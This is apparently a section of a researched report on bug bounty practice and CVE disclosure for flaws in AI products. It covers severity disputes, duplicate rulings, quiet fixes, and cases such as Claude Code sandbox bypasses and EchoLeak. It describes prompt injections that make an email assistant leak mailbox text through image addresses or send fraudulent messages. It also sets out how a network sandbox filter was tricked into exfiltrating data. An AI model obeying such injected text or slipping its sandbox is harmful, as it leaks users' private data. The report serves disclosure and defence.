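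HackerOne advises vendors to tie rewards for AI flaws to severity. HackerOne's *AI Security Bounty Engagement Best Practices* suggests the following amounts.

| Severity | Minimum for a product with some controls and testing | Competitive rate for a thoroughly tested product |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| High | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Medium | $750 | $2,000 |
| Low | $250 | $500 |

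On the minimum scale, the coding agent's flaw would earn $5,000, $2,000 or $750, depending on which of the three CVSS scores the vendor accepted. The reporter therefore has a reason to argue for the worst case, and the vendor to argue against it. Even HackerOne's sample criteria leave room for such disputes. They rate revealing "hidden system prompts" as high severity, with a $5,000 reward, and leaking an assistant's "original conditioning prompt(s)" as low, with a $500 reward. The rating apparently depends on whether the text is sensitive.

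Most programmes don't pay by severity alone. Google's current AI programme also bases rewards on the product's tier. Search and the Gemini apps are flagships, while TechRadar puts Jules, Google's coding agent, in a lower tier. The top reward for changing a victim's account or data is $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one, according to SecurityWeek. For stealing sensitive data, the maximum is $15,000 in both tiers and $10,000 in the lowest. Bonuses for a good or novel report can raise the largest reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

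Tiers make sense for a vendor with a limited budget, because a flaw in a product with a billion users can do more total harm than the same flaw in a niche tool, even though each user of the niche tool is no safer. A CVSS base score ignores the number of users, so a flaw's score and payment can differ without either being wrong.

Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic reduces payouts in several similar ways. It treats flaws in its GitHub Actions as non-core, along with flaws in any beta or research preview product during its first month. It pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. If Anthropic passes a report to another company and that company fixes the flaw, Anthropic may choose to pay the reporter $100.

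The best argument for the beta rule is that a new product has many flaws, and the vendor's own engineers are probably still finding them. Paying full price in the first month would mean buying many reports of flaws the vendor was about to find itself. But customers who try the product that month are fully exposed to those flaws, and outside help would protect them soonest then. The beta rule wouldn't have explained Guan's $100 even if it had existed at the time, because he reported the flaw about two months after the product came out. The rule on GitHub Actions might have explained it.

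Panels also have discretion over rewards. Under the older abuse rules, Google could pay more for an unusually clever flaw and less for one that needed unusual user interaction. It could also split one report into several bugs or pay a single reward for several related reports. The $1,337 it paid Guan matches three cells in that programme's reward table, including medium impact with medium probability. This is weak evidence of how Google judged the attack, because AI reports had probably moved to the new programme by then and Google uses 1337, an old hacker spelling of "elite", throughout its rewards.

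Separating payment from severity gives a vendor less reason to score a flaw too low, because a lower score doesn't save it money. But it is worse for researchers, who may take their next finding to a programme that publishes its prices, or not look at the product at all.

### When reporter and vendor disagree

In their review of earlier work, Piao and colleagues report that studies have repeatedly found bug hunters frustrated by disputes over severity, slow responses and limited feedback. The new AI programmes haven't clearly made such disputes rarer. Most of the 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws pay the same for them as for conventional flaws, so reporters and vendors still have to agree on a severity level, using levels that weren't designed for AI flaws.

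An OpenAI case from 2026 shows how much a rating can change. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a ChatGPT answer that seemed to contain a stranger's medical information. The first report was closed as "Not reproducible" and a follow-up as a duplicate. After a third report, OpenAI reopened the case and said an internal review had validated a technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions". It rated the issue P1 and paid $2,000.

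Uzonyi's account says both that OpenAI confirmed the information was real and belonged to another user, and that OpenAI did not confirm this. The report may have been rated P1 partly because Uzonyi filed it as a prompt injection, which is P1 by default on Bugcrowd, although the account says that no injection took place. The reward was a tenth of the $20,000 maximum in OpenAI's 2024 rules, which would be low for a confirmed leak of medical records but less surprising for a rare fault with uncertain consequences.

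Uzonyi's main argument holds whatever the information was. A language model can invent a convincing medical record, so a reviewer who can't reproduce the answer may reasonably suspect the model made it up. Comparing the text with the company's own records could settle the question, while repeating the prompt won't. Only the vendor can make that comparison, and Uzonyi wants it done before anyone closes such a report.

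A reporter who can't persuade the vendor can ask the platform to mediate. The platform's staff can review the evidence and present the reporter's case again, but the vendor usually makes the final decision. Mediation is most likely to work when the disagreement is narrow. A reporter who is told only that a flaw is "medium" can do little except repeat that it's serious. If the vendor also supplies the full vector, the reporter can see that the dispute is about, say, user interaction, and send a recording of the attack running without any user action.

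## How duplicates are decided when reports arrive in bulk

Most programmes pay only for the first report of a flaw. A vendor may therefore accept everything in a later report, including the claimed severity, and still close it as a duplicate without paying the reporter.

Deciding whether two reports match also takes judgement. According to HackerOne's *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal*, researchers describe the same flaw in very different ways. One writes a single sentence, and another sends a video and a multi-step demonstration.

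### The duplicate test

The platforms' guidance differs in detail, but a reviewer who followed it would do roughly this:

1. Check whether both reports concern the same component.
2. Identify the root cause of each, meaning the specific mistake in the code or design that made the attack possible.
3. Ask whether one fix would resolve both. If each needs its own fix, they are separate flaws.
4. Compare the dates, and check that the earlier record describes the flaw well enough for someone to reproduce it.
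5. Establish whether the earlier record is another outsider's report or the vendor's own.

Most decisions about duplicates depend on whether fixing the first flaw would also have fixed the other. Anderson's *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports* recommends this test to customers of the bounty platform Intigriti, and HackerOne's *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework* uses it too. Two different attacks on one input field are duplicates, but the same kind of mistake in two fields counts as two flaws.

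The test is harder to apply when a mistake recurs throughout a product, which HackerOne calls a systemic issue. In HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards*, the usual practice is to "fully reward the first three reports" and then pay one discretionary bonus for the rest. If someone sends seven reports of the same missing check in a small web application, the first three earn full bounties. Four gaps in a large application all earn full bounties if each needs a change to a different line of code.

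Anthropic's May 2026 rules are stricter, which HackerOne allows. Under them, "multiple vulnerabilities caused by one underlying issue will be awarded one bounty." When two people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only for "the first report that was received", and only if it can fully reproduce the flaw from that report. This condition could matter a lot for AI flaws, because if a prompt injection works only some of the time, the bounty could go to a later reporter who demonstrates it better.

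Anthropic is also working on a broad fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt. It still welcomes reports of new bypasses, but warns that "it is likely that reports will be closed as duplicates" if the fix will cover them. A report can therefore be closed as a duplicate before the fix is finished.

There is a good case for Anthropic's approach, because a vendor that keeps receiving new ways around one weak control should replace the control, and paying for each variation in the meantime would be wasteful. But Anthropic gives no completion date, and a reporter can't check what the repair will cover. Intigriti gives cleaner advice, which is to take that kind of flaw out of scope during the repair, bring it back afterwards, and still treat reports received before the change as valid. Anthropic could make its own approach fairer by retesting the attacks in the closed reports against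 the finished repair and paying for any that still work.

### Three injections, and one, two or three bounties

Suppose an assistant reads a user's email and can also send messages. Three researchers each report that hidden text in an incoming email can take control of it, with different effects:

- In report A, the assistant adds an image to its summary, and the image's web address carries private text from the mailbox to the attacker.
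- In report B, the image's address contains nothing private, but loading it tells the attacker when the user read the summary and from which internet address.
- In report C, the assistant sends a fraudulent message to the user's contacts.

The vendor can fix A and B together by blocking images from sites it hasn't approved. C needs a different fix, such as asking the user before the assistant sends anything. Suppose C arrives last, and the vendor rates A and C as high and B as low, paying the minimums HackerOne suggests, $2,000 for high and $250 for low.

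| Reports grouped by | Groups | Reports paid | Total if A arrives first | Total if B arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause, defined as "prompt injection" | A, B and C together | 1 | $2,000 | $250 |
| Fix | A with B; C alone | 2 | $4,000 | $2,250 |
| Harm | Each alone | 3 | $4,250 | $4,250 |

Grouping reports by harm is too generous. The vendor pays twice for one repair to image loading, and researchers could keep earning bounties by thinking up new ways to exploit the same flaw.

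Grouping everything under "prompt injection" is worse. A root cause is useful for this purpose only if the vendor can fix it, and nobody has a reliable fix for a model's inability to tell instructions from data, so the vendor can't check whether fixing A would also have stopped C. Under this grouping, the first injection reported would make every later one a duplicate indefinitely, which is the practice Thacker objects to. The vendor would block the images, close all three reports, and leave the assistant able to defraud the user's contacts.

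Bugcrowd rejects the same reasoning for an older kind of flaw. Its *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* gives the example of a vendor that receives ten SQL injection findings affecting different queries, pays for one and marks the rest as duplicates. Bugcrowd calls this misguided because findings in the same class aren't necessarily the same vulnerability.

Grouping by fix gives the most sensible result, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the reward depends on which report arrives first. If B comes first, the researcher who reported a minor privacy leak collects $250, and the one who showed that the image flaw could empty a mailbox gets nothing. HackerOne suggests that the vendor keep the duplicate status but pay a bonus when the later report demonstrates a broader impact. The vendor should also raise the severity of the original report, or its engineers may give a serious flaw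 low priority.

The other weakness is that the vendor chooses the fix. If it cut the assistant off from all outside addresses and recipients, that one change would stop all three attacks, and the three flaws would count as one. That's fair if the vendor makes the change, but not if it cites a sweeping redesign to justify closing the reports and then ships something narrower.

A narrow fix should end up costing the vendor more, because HackerOne's standards count a way around a fix as a new report once the vendor has marked the original as resolved. In HackerOne's example, a vendor blocks an attack with a filter instead of repairing the flaw, then owes a second, identical bounty when the researcher gets past the filter. Anthropic responded to Guan's first attack by blocking a single command, which looks like the kind of fix this rule is meant to discourage.

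### A flaw Anthropic had already fixed

The earlier record may be the vendor's own, as it was when Guan reported another flaw in Claude Code. Claude Code's network sandbox sends outgoing traffic through a filter that checks each address against a list the user has approved. The list can include wildcards, such as one that covers every address ending in google.com.

According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Guan found that the filter and the operating system read an address differently when it had a special character in the middle. The filter allowed the connection because the address had an approved ending, but the operating system stopped reading at the special character and connected to the attacker's server.

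The attack worked only if the user had a wildcard on the list and the attacker could run code inside the sandbox, for example through a prompt injection. The attacker could then send out any credentials, source code or other private data the sandbox could access. Guan dates the flaw to 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available, and advises affected users to treat the whole period as a possible leak. Neither SecurityWeek nor The Register reported any theft.

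Anthropic said its own security team had found the flaw first. It committed the fix to a public code repository on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan submitted his report through HackerOne on 3 April, and Anthropic closed it as a duplicate of an internal finding. He published his account on 20 May. Guan says version 2.1.90 ended the exposure, and neither news report explains the difference.

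Guan doesn't dispute Anthropic's timeline. "That is not the core issue," he told Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*. He objects that an attacker could bypass a boundary users had set themselves, and that Anthropic published no advisory, CVE or changelog note about the flaw. An earlier bypass of the same sandbox received an identifier, CVE-2025-66479. Guan thinks a broken sandbox is worse than none, because people without one know they are unprotected.

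Given these dates, Anthropic's ruling was correct. The two records described the same mistake in the same component, one fix resolved both, and Anthropic's record was a week older. But the ruling only determines whether Guan should be paid. It doesn't answer his complaint about notice, because users had been exposed for just as long regardless of who found the flaw.

The lack of notice may have caused the duplicate report. If the release notes for 2.1.88 had mentioned a sandbox fix, Guan would have had three days to see it before he filed.

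### Proof that the vendor knew first

Guan's case has better evidence than most because Anthropic made the fix in public, so anyone can look up what it changed and when. But the commit proves only that the company repaired the code. Outsiders still rely on Anthropic's statement that its security team had recognised the flaw.

When the earlier record is a private ticket, the reporter has much less to go on. A vendor that wrongly claims prior knowledge saves a bounty, and the reporter has almost no way to find out. Vendors and platforms differ widely in what they offer:

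| Source | What the reporter gets |
|---|---|
| HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports* | Access to the original report if the vendor agrees, or just its number |
| Salesforce's *Achieve success with your vulnerability report* | An explanation, with general details of the earlier flaw "if possible" |
| Cantina's *My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree* | No access to the original; an appeal needs new proof that the flaw is different |

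Under Cantina's rule, the reporter has to supply proof, such as a different root cause or attack path, or technical detail missing from the original report, without seeing that report.

HackerOne advises vendors to call a report an internal duplicate only if they can show that they already knew about the flaw. As evidence, a vendor can send a written statement with the tracking reference and discovery date, a summary cleared for outsiders, or a redacted screenshot. The evidence should be clearly dated and refer to the same root cause as the report. HackerOne describes this as guidance with "no enforcement mechanism".

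That seems about the right minimum, and vendors have little reason to refuse it. If the flaw is already fixed, naming the version that fixed it reveals very little. If it isn't, the reporter already knows how the attack works and will learn almost nothing new from a date and a one-sentence description of the cause. But if the match is mistaken, describing the earlier flaw would reveal a second one, so the vendor could instead show the full record to the platform's staff and let them compare the two.

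Evidence that a vendor already knew about a flaw is even stronger if someone outside the company holds it before the report arrives. Anderson recommends that vendors give Intigriti's reviewers a list of known vulnerabilities. The list is meant to save time, but it would also prevent a vendor from falsely claiming, after reading a report, that it already knew about the flaw.

Even a vendor that did already know about a flaw shouldn't be able to treat new reports of it as duplicates forever. HackerOne suggests that vendors stop doing so once a critical flaw has gone unfixed for 90 days, a high-severity one for 180 days, or any flaw for a year. After that, a new report would earn a full or partial bounty. Having to pay for the new report might prompt a vendor to act if it ignored the first one.

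### More reports than reviewers can check

Reviewers have less and less time for this kind of care. At curl, a widely used data transfer tool, the share of bounty reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*. The team had to check more than twenty reports on average to find a real flaw, up from fewer than seven. Curl later cancelled its bounty.

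Three large companies changed their programmes in the second half of 2026 or were already enforcing new limits by then. GitHub lowered its public rewards and created a permanent invitation-only programme for researchers with a good record. According to GitHub (2026), the new amounts apply to reports made from 27 July.

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
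| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub wants to reward better reports rather than more of them. It cut public rewards by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw previously earned between $20,000 and more than $30,000 in the public programme. Researchers without a high enough HackerOne Signal can submit up to four reports while they establish a record.

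GitHub's change also makes each ruling matter more to researchers. A researcher qualifies for the private programme with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones. If GitHub rates a newcomer's critical flaw as high, the newcomer immediately loses $5,000 and still needs another high-severity finding to reach the better rates.

Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once. It introduced the cap in June, according to 9to5Mac, along with a 30-day wait for anyone who reaches it. Researchers can ask for a higher limit at any time.

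The cap drew attention in August because it had held up a serious report from Bynario, a seven-person security company in Milan. Bynario had sent Apple eight reports in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 potential flaws in macOS within three weeks, according to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*. One of them, now CVE-2026-43760, was in an old password method for screen sharing. Someone who had already logged in that way could read protected files and then take full control of the Mac. TechSpot puts the flaw's black-market value at up to $200,000.

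Accounts differ on how many reports got through. TechSpot reports that the cap initially blocked five, while MacRumors reports in *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) that Bynario submitted five that year before it reached the limit. Apple contacted Bynario and began reviewing its findings after the Financial Times took up the story.

Because Apple caps open reports, a researcher can send fewer new ones when Apple is slow to close the earlier ones. GitHub's approach at least distinguishes between people with good records and those without, although it is harder on a newcomer with several real findings.

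Google went furthest. In March 2026 it began asking for stronger proof, such as a fix that the project had already accepted, for some tiers of its open-source bounty programme. CSO Online (2026) described this as a refusal of AI-generated reports, but the Google statement it quotes was only about proof. From 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme, which covers projects such as Angular and the Go language. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid".

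The pause doesn't affect reports from before October, and Google has promised an update on it in the first quarter of 2027. Google may still accept some reports through its cloud programme, and it pays for security improvements to its open-source projects through a separate scheme.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded rewards for open-source projects including Node.js, also paused its payouts in 2026. HackerOne said AI had shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Better proof would help Google's reviewers discard false reports, but it wouldn't help a volunteer who receives more reports of real flaws than they have time to fix.

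### Whether secrecy still protects users

Real flaws found with AI also tend to be reported more than once. In April 2026, this started a long argument on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source software security, over whether projects should still handle such reports under embargo. During an embargo, everyone involved keeps the flaw secret while the maintainers prepare a fix.

Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, opened the discussion with *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Stanley (2026) was "sorely tempted" to assume that anyone else could easily find a flaw that a researcher had found with a language model, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) went further, arguing that if one person finds a flaw with a public model, others can ask the model a similar question, and an attacker who does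 so won't report the answer. Bachmeyer therefore thinks maintainers should treat these flaws as already public and fix them in the open, especially since secrecy slows the work down.

Lang (2026), of Red Hat's cryptography team, was seeing independent groups report the same flaw while it was still under embargo. At Samba, which lets different operating systems share files, "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported more than once, according to Bagnall (2026). The Linux kernel's documentation now says that several researchers using AI often find the same bug on the same day, according to Slashdot. It directs reporters to send such bugs openly to the responsible maintainers instead of the private security list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*.

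These are impressions from busy people, not measurements, but they come from separate projects and agree with each other. The sandbox bypass is also consistent with them. It had existed for five months when Anthropic fixed it and Guan reported it within a week of each other, although neither news account indicates that Anthropic or Guan used AI to find it.

How much an embargo helps depends on how soon someone else finds the flaw. If others rediscover a third of flaws within 90 days, at a steady rate, they would rediscover about 13% within 30 days and about 4% within ten, so a short embargo would keep most of its value. But if many researchers run the same new tool in the same week, as kernel developers' experience suggests, the second discovery may come on the first day, and shortening the embargo won't help much.

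Stanley also passed on several substantial replies from colleagues in favour of secrecy. Some model providers promise not to learn from business customers' prompts. New information takes around six months to reach a public model, twice as long as OpenStack's maximum embargo of 90 days. Searching with these models also takes time and money, so a flaw that one person found isn't necessarily trivial for the next person to find. The first two replies address Stanley's worry that a model might pass on one user's findings to another, but not Bachmeyer's argument, which requires only that two people use the same tool.

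Bagnall raised the more difficult objection that language models also make it easier to work out an attack from a published fix, so it matters more that everyone installs the fix at the same time. How easily they can do that depends on the product. A desktop program may update itself overnight, while some organisations employ engineers full-time to plan their OpenStack upgrades. By the same reasoning, the vendor of a hosted AI service has little need for a long embargo, but one whose customers install the software themselves may still need some secrecy.

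A reporter posting as ROI AI (2026) doubted that duplicates were so common. ROI AI had sent OpenStack a dozen reports, and Stanley hadn't called any of them invalid or duplicate. At Samba's duplicate rate, someone else should have found several of the twelve too. But ROI AI may have been first each time, and Bachmeyer replied that many maintainers no longer answer bad AI-generated reports at all. ROI AI's stronger complaint was that OpenStack had made one of its serious reports public. ROI AI wouldn't have sent that report if it had known this would happen. A project that drops embargoes should say so before people report.

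ROI AI and Bachmeyer partly agree about how a vendor should use a duplicate report. ROI AI considers it a sign that the flaw deserves priority, and Bachmeyer allows that it may be a reason to drop the embargo and fix the flaw faster. A vendor that simply closes the second report loses this information. It could at least move the original report up its list, since two people have now found the flaw.

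Stanley decided to keep embargoes, but reminded colleagues to use them only when necessary and to be careful about discussing secret flaws with public AI services. Willy Tarreau, a long-time Linux kernel maintainer, had already gone further. He thinks embargoes now work against security, so he removes unneeded details from the description of a fix and releases the fix immediately (Tarreau, 2026).

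This gets the repair to users quickly without pointing attackers to the flaw, but it makes the repair easy to overlook. Yves-Alexis Perez, quoted in a reply by Greg KH (2026), wrote that people who build on other projects' code can't examine every change, and "definitely miss things here and there without a heads up". Guan had made much the same complaint about the sandbox.

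## Fixes made without a CVE or a public advisory

Before his complaint about the sandbox bypass, Guan had complained about another quiet fix to Claude Code. In November 2025, Anthropic fixed a simpler flaw in the same sandbox without telling users that the flaw affected their security.

According to Anthropic's documentation, leaving the sandbox's list of approved addresses empty was the strictest setting and blocked all network access. In practice it allowed unlimited access, because the code applied the restrictions only if the list had at least one entry.

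A programmer raised the problem on GitHub on 18 November, and Guan, who had found it independently, reported it three days later. On 24 November Anthropic fixed the library that runs the sandbox, and on 26 November it shipped the fix in Claude Code 2.0.55. The release note mentioned only a fix to how a proxy looks up addresses. On 2 December the flaw received an identifier, CVE-2025-66479, with a severity score of 1.8 out of 10. The identifier was issued for the library, sandbox-runtime, and not for Claude Code. SecurityWeek quotes Guan's objection that this was "a library most Claude Code users do not know exists".

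### What users lose

Many companies run scanners that compare the software on their machines with the CVE list and flag any version that needs an update. A scanner looking for Claude Code by name would have found no entry for this flaw, even on a machine still running the vulnerable version 2.0.54. A more thorough scanner might have recognised the library inside Claude Code, but such matching is unreliable. At a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), which runs the list, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat explained that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component with the products that contain it.

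Customers who aren't told about a flaw also don't know to check whether it has already affected them. Updating Claude Code fixed the flaw but didn't show whether any data had already leaked. A team that knew the sandbox had been off could have checked its network logs from the sandbox's release on 20 October to 26 November, and perhaps replaced passwords and keys.

Vulnerability scanners are useful mostly for software that customers install, because a hosted service leaves no old versions to flag. Customers of both installed and hosted products may need to check whether a flaw affected them before it was fixed.

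### Who decides that a flaw gets a CVE

Guan asked for a separate CVE for Claude Code, and Anthropic answered that the root cause was in the library. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) prohibit a CNA from assigning more than one CVE when several products are vulnerable because they share the same code, which supports Anthropic's answer. Guan had pointed to React and Next.js, two popular web development tools that each received a CVE for a shared flaw in December 2025. But the CVE list now shows the Next.js identifier as rejected because it duplicated React's.

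The rules support Guan's position on notice. Products that share vulnerable code also share the CVE, so the record could have listed Claude Code as affected alongside the library. The rules also recommend that a product's advisory cite the CVE of the library it uses, but this applies only if the vendor publishes an advisory, which Anthropic didn't do for Claude Code. Both provisions were probably in force at the time, since the rules' revision history lists no change to either since May 2025. However, they bind CNAs, and Anthropic wasn't yet one.

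The CVE rules define a vulnerability partly as a set of conditions that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". HackerOne's definition mentions only an expressed policy, so a vendor that never promised a protection has a weaker case under the CVE rules for denying that a flaw is a vulnerability. Under those rules, CVE Numbering Authorities should also accept a vendor's finding that its product has a vulnerability, but no matching rule covers a vendor's finding that it doesn't.

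A CNA should assign a CVE if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability in a product it covers and the flaw is public or likely to become so. It should also disclose the flaw publicly if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone else needs to act or assess their own risk. If a CNA can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign the CVE. These are all recommendations, so a CNA can depart from them without breaking a mandatory rule.

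Two rules that the CVE Program revised in August 2026 are relevant to Rehberger's attack on auto mode. Under the first, bypassing "inherently imperfect detection" should not count as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Anthropic gave a similar reason for closing his report. Under the second, CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it causes surprising security behaviour that the vendor hasn't properly documented. Rehberger could argue that auto mode, as a default, met that description. The CVE Program expects disputes about defaults and leaves them largely to the CNA's judgement.

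The rules also provide a test for OX's dispute with Anthropic over MCP. If a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product's functions or specification, the CNA has to check whether they can be used securely. If they can, each vulnerable product needs its own CVE. Otherwise, a single CVE covers the shared design. Developers can use Anthropic's kits safely by preventing outsiders from influencing the command, so the CVEs that OX obtained for individual products fit the rule. CNAs should assign CVEs whether or not a fix is available, so if Google accepts that the Gemini CLI flaw is real, its reply that it planned neither a CVE nor an early fix is harder to defend.

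### Disputing a refusal

Anyone seeking a CVE must first ask the CNA whose scope best fits the flaw, often the vendor itself, because that CNA has the right of first refusal. If it refuses, the researcher's options depend on whether the flaw is already public. In the table, a "Root" is an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs, and a "CNA of last resort" handles flaws that no other CNA will assign a CVE to.

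| Situation | Next step |
|---|---|
| The flaw is public, and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours | A Root must decide whether it is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must have another CNA assign a CVE within a further 72 hours |
| The flaw is private, and the vendor finds no vulnerability | The researcher must use the dispute procedure |
| The flaw is private, and the vendor accepts it but won't assign a CVE | The researcher can seek one from a CNA of last resort without a dispute |

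A researcher who publishes can therefore get a decision from someone other than the vendor within about a week, while one who keeps the flaw private must first argue with the vendor. This gives researchers a reason to publish early, even though the system depends on private reporting. The August revision also limits vendors' power to prevent publication. A CNA must offer a way to request a CVE without accepting terms that restrict the CVE's assignment and publication, or it gives up its right of first refusal. A vendor whose only reporting route is a bounty programme that forbids publication could lose that right.

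The dispute procedure is slower. Under the version the CVE Program adopted in 2022, a CNA had three business days to acknowledge a dispute and normally another five to rule on it. A researcher who lost could appeal to the Root, then to the organisation above the Root, and finally to a council that could decline to hear the case. The CVE Board approved a revised policy in July 2025.

Vendors don't always have the final say. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a case in which a second CNA challenged a vendor's handling of a researcher's report and then published the CVE record itself.

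Other disputes end with a record tagged "disputed". In April 2026 the security company VulnCheck assigned a CVE to a flaw in Claude Code that let a malicious file path run commands, and scored it 8.4. NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, marks it as disputed. According to the vulnerability search site Vulners, the responsible CVE Numbering Authority rejected the next identifier in the sequence, also for Claude Code, because the tool's help text already warned people to use the feature only in folders they trust.

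Anthropic now has more say over whether flaws in its products get CVEs. Callahan reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that the company became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026, so an outsider who wants a CVE for a flaw in Claude Code must first give Anthropic the chance to assign it. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI labs assign CVEs to flaws that their models find, but not in the products of a vendor that is itself a CNA, so rival labs can't bypass Anthropic.

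### What followed when a vendor rejected a flaw

A disputed tag can have serious consequences for users, as it did with Ray, an open-source system for spreading AI work across many computers. Anyone who could reach Ray's control interface could run code on those computers without logging in. When researchers reported this in 2023, Anyscale, the company behind Ray, replied that people should run Ray only inside a strictly controlled network. The flaw became CVE-2023-48022, with a disputed tag, and many scanners didn't report it. In March 2024 the security company Oligo announced that attackers had been exploiting the flaw for about seven months and had broken into hundreds of Ray installations.

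Anyscale's answer matched its documentation, and users who followed its advice were much safer. The tag isn't solely to blame, because the victims had exposed Ray to the internet. But those were the users a scanner warning would have helped most. Under the current CVE rules, a default that allows direct exploitation should count as a vulnerability, though a CNA may decide otherwise if the default is well documented and widely known. Ray's default was documented, but the number of exposed installations suggests that it wasn't widely known.

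### Whether AI flaws belong on the list

A CNA may no longer refuse a CVE solely because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. The CVE Program (2024) summed up the change at a workshop for CNAs as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" Agreeing on which AI flaws qualify has been harder. The CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" when its AI working group surveyed members about specific cases.

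By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products, covering prompt injection among other flaws. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group stressed that most problems arise in applications that use AI models, not in the models. Board members wanted more precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from general weaknesses and attack methods. Thacker and Miessler disagree about much the same distinction in the case of prompt injection.

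NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case against assigning CVEs to models themselves. NVIDIA argues that a CVE should help people find and fix a particular flaw, but a CVE for vulnerability to jailbreaks would apply to nearly every model. It compares a model to a database that correctly answers a malicious query passed on by an application. It allows one possible exception, for a model that someone deliberately corrupted during training, because users can identify and replace that particular file.

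NVIDIA supplies both models and software for running them, so its argument doesn't exempt all its own products. The argument also does little to justify withholding a CVE for an agent. Claude Code's sandbox is ordinary software, and so is the part of a GitHub agent that passes credentials to the model, so by NVIDIA's reasoning flaws in either should get a CVE.

### When the vendor updates the service for everyone

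Cloud companies used to say nothing about flaws they had fixed on their own servers unless customers had to act. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft promised to issue a CVE for every critical vulnerability in its cloud services, even if customers have nothing to install, so that it and its partners could learn from them. Microsoft also added a filter for customers who don't want to read these notices. The organizations that assign CVEs, called CNAs, must tag records of vulnerabilities that affect only hosted services.

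Microsoft was still publishing these notices in May 2026, when it assigned a CVE to an Azure DevOps flaw rated 10, the maximum severity score. Security Point Break (2026) also describes a 2025 flaw in Power Pages, Microsoft's hosted website builder, which attackers exploited before Microsoft fixed it. Customers therefore had good reason to check their own sites, even though Microsoft was responsible for the fix.

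OpenAI (2025) takes nearly the opposite position. Its policy as a CNA is to assign CVEs for important flaws in software it distributes, but generally not for flaws on its servers. OpenAI gives no reason for the distinction, and the CVE rules don't allow a CNA to refuse a CVE just because a product is hosted. The policy may also weaken OpenAI's control over the decision, because when a vendor has announced in advance that it won't assign a CVE, a Root must rule on the flaw once it is public.

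The table shows how the two companies handled three flaws in hosted AI products.

| Flaw | Vendor's rating | CVE | What customers had reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | Critical, 9.3 | CVE-2025-32711 | Consider what data Copilot could have leaked |
| Missing audit log entries, in Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | Important | None | Treat earlier logs as incomplete |
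| Exposed reasoning, in OpenAI's compaction feature (2026) | None published | None reported | Nothing |

EchoLeak let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and published a CVE, as its 2024 promise required.

The second flaw affected the audit log, which companies use to check who has opened which file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* dates the discovery to 4 July 2025. If someone asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it, the log entry was empty, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. An employee could therefore read confidential files through Copilot and leave no usable trace. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 August and, according to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Vulnerability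 Breaks Audit Logs*, declined to issue a CVE because the fix reached users automatically. Zack Korman, who reported the flaw, said in Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* that customers' audit logs were wrong and Microsoft did not plan to tell them.

Microsoft's reason was weak, since its 2024 promise applied whether or not customers had to install anything. The flaw's rating was a better defence, because the promise covered only critical flaws and this one was rated "important", one level lower. But severity is a poor guide to who needs to know about a flaw. A hospital that relied on its logs to show who had read patients' records needed to know that those logs might have gaps. The CVE rules recommend disclosure whenever customers have to assess their own risk, regardless of severity.

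A fix to a hosted service can also stop working. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft's agent-building tool failed to log. Microsoft rated that flaw important too and restored the logging by 5 October 2025. Datadog later found that two of the four were again sometimes missing from the log, as they still were in March 2026. Customers who had never heard of the original flaw would have had little reason to check that these changes were being logged.

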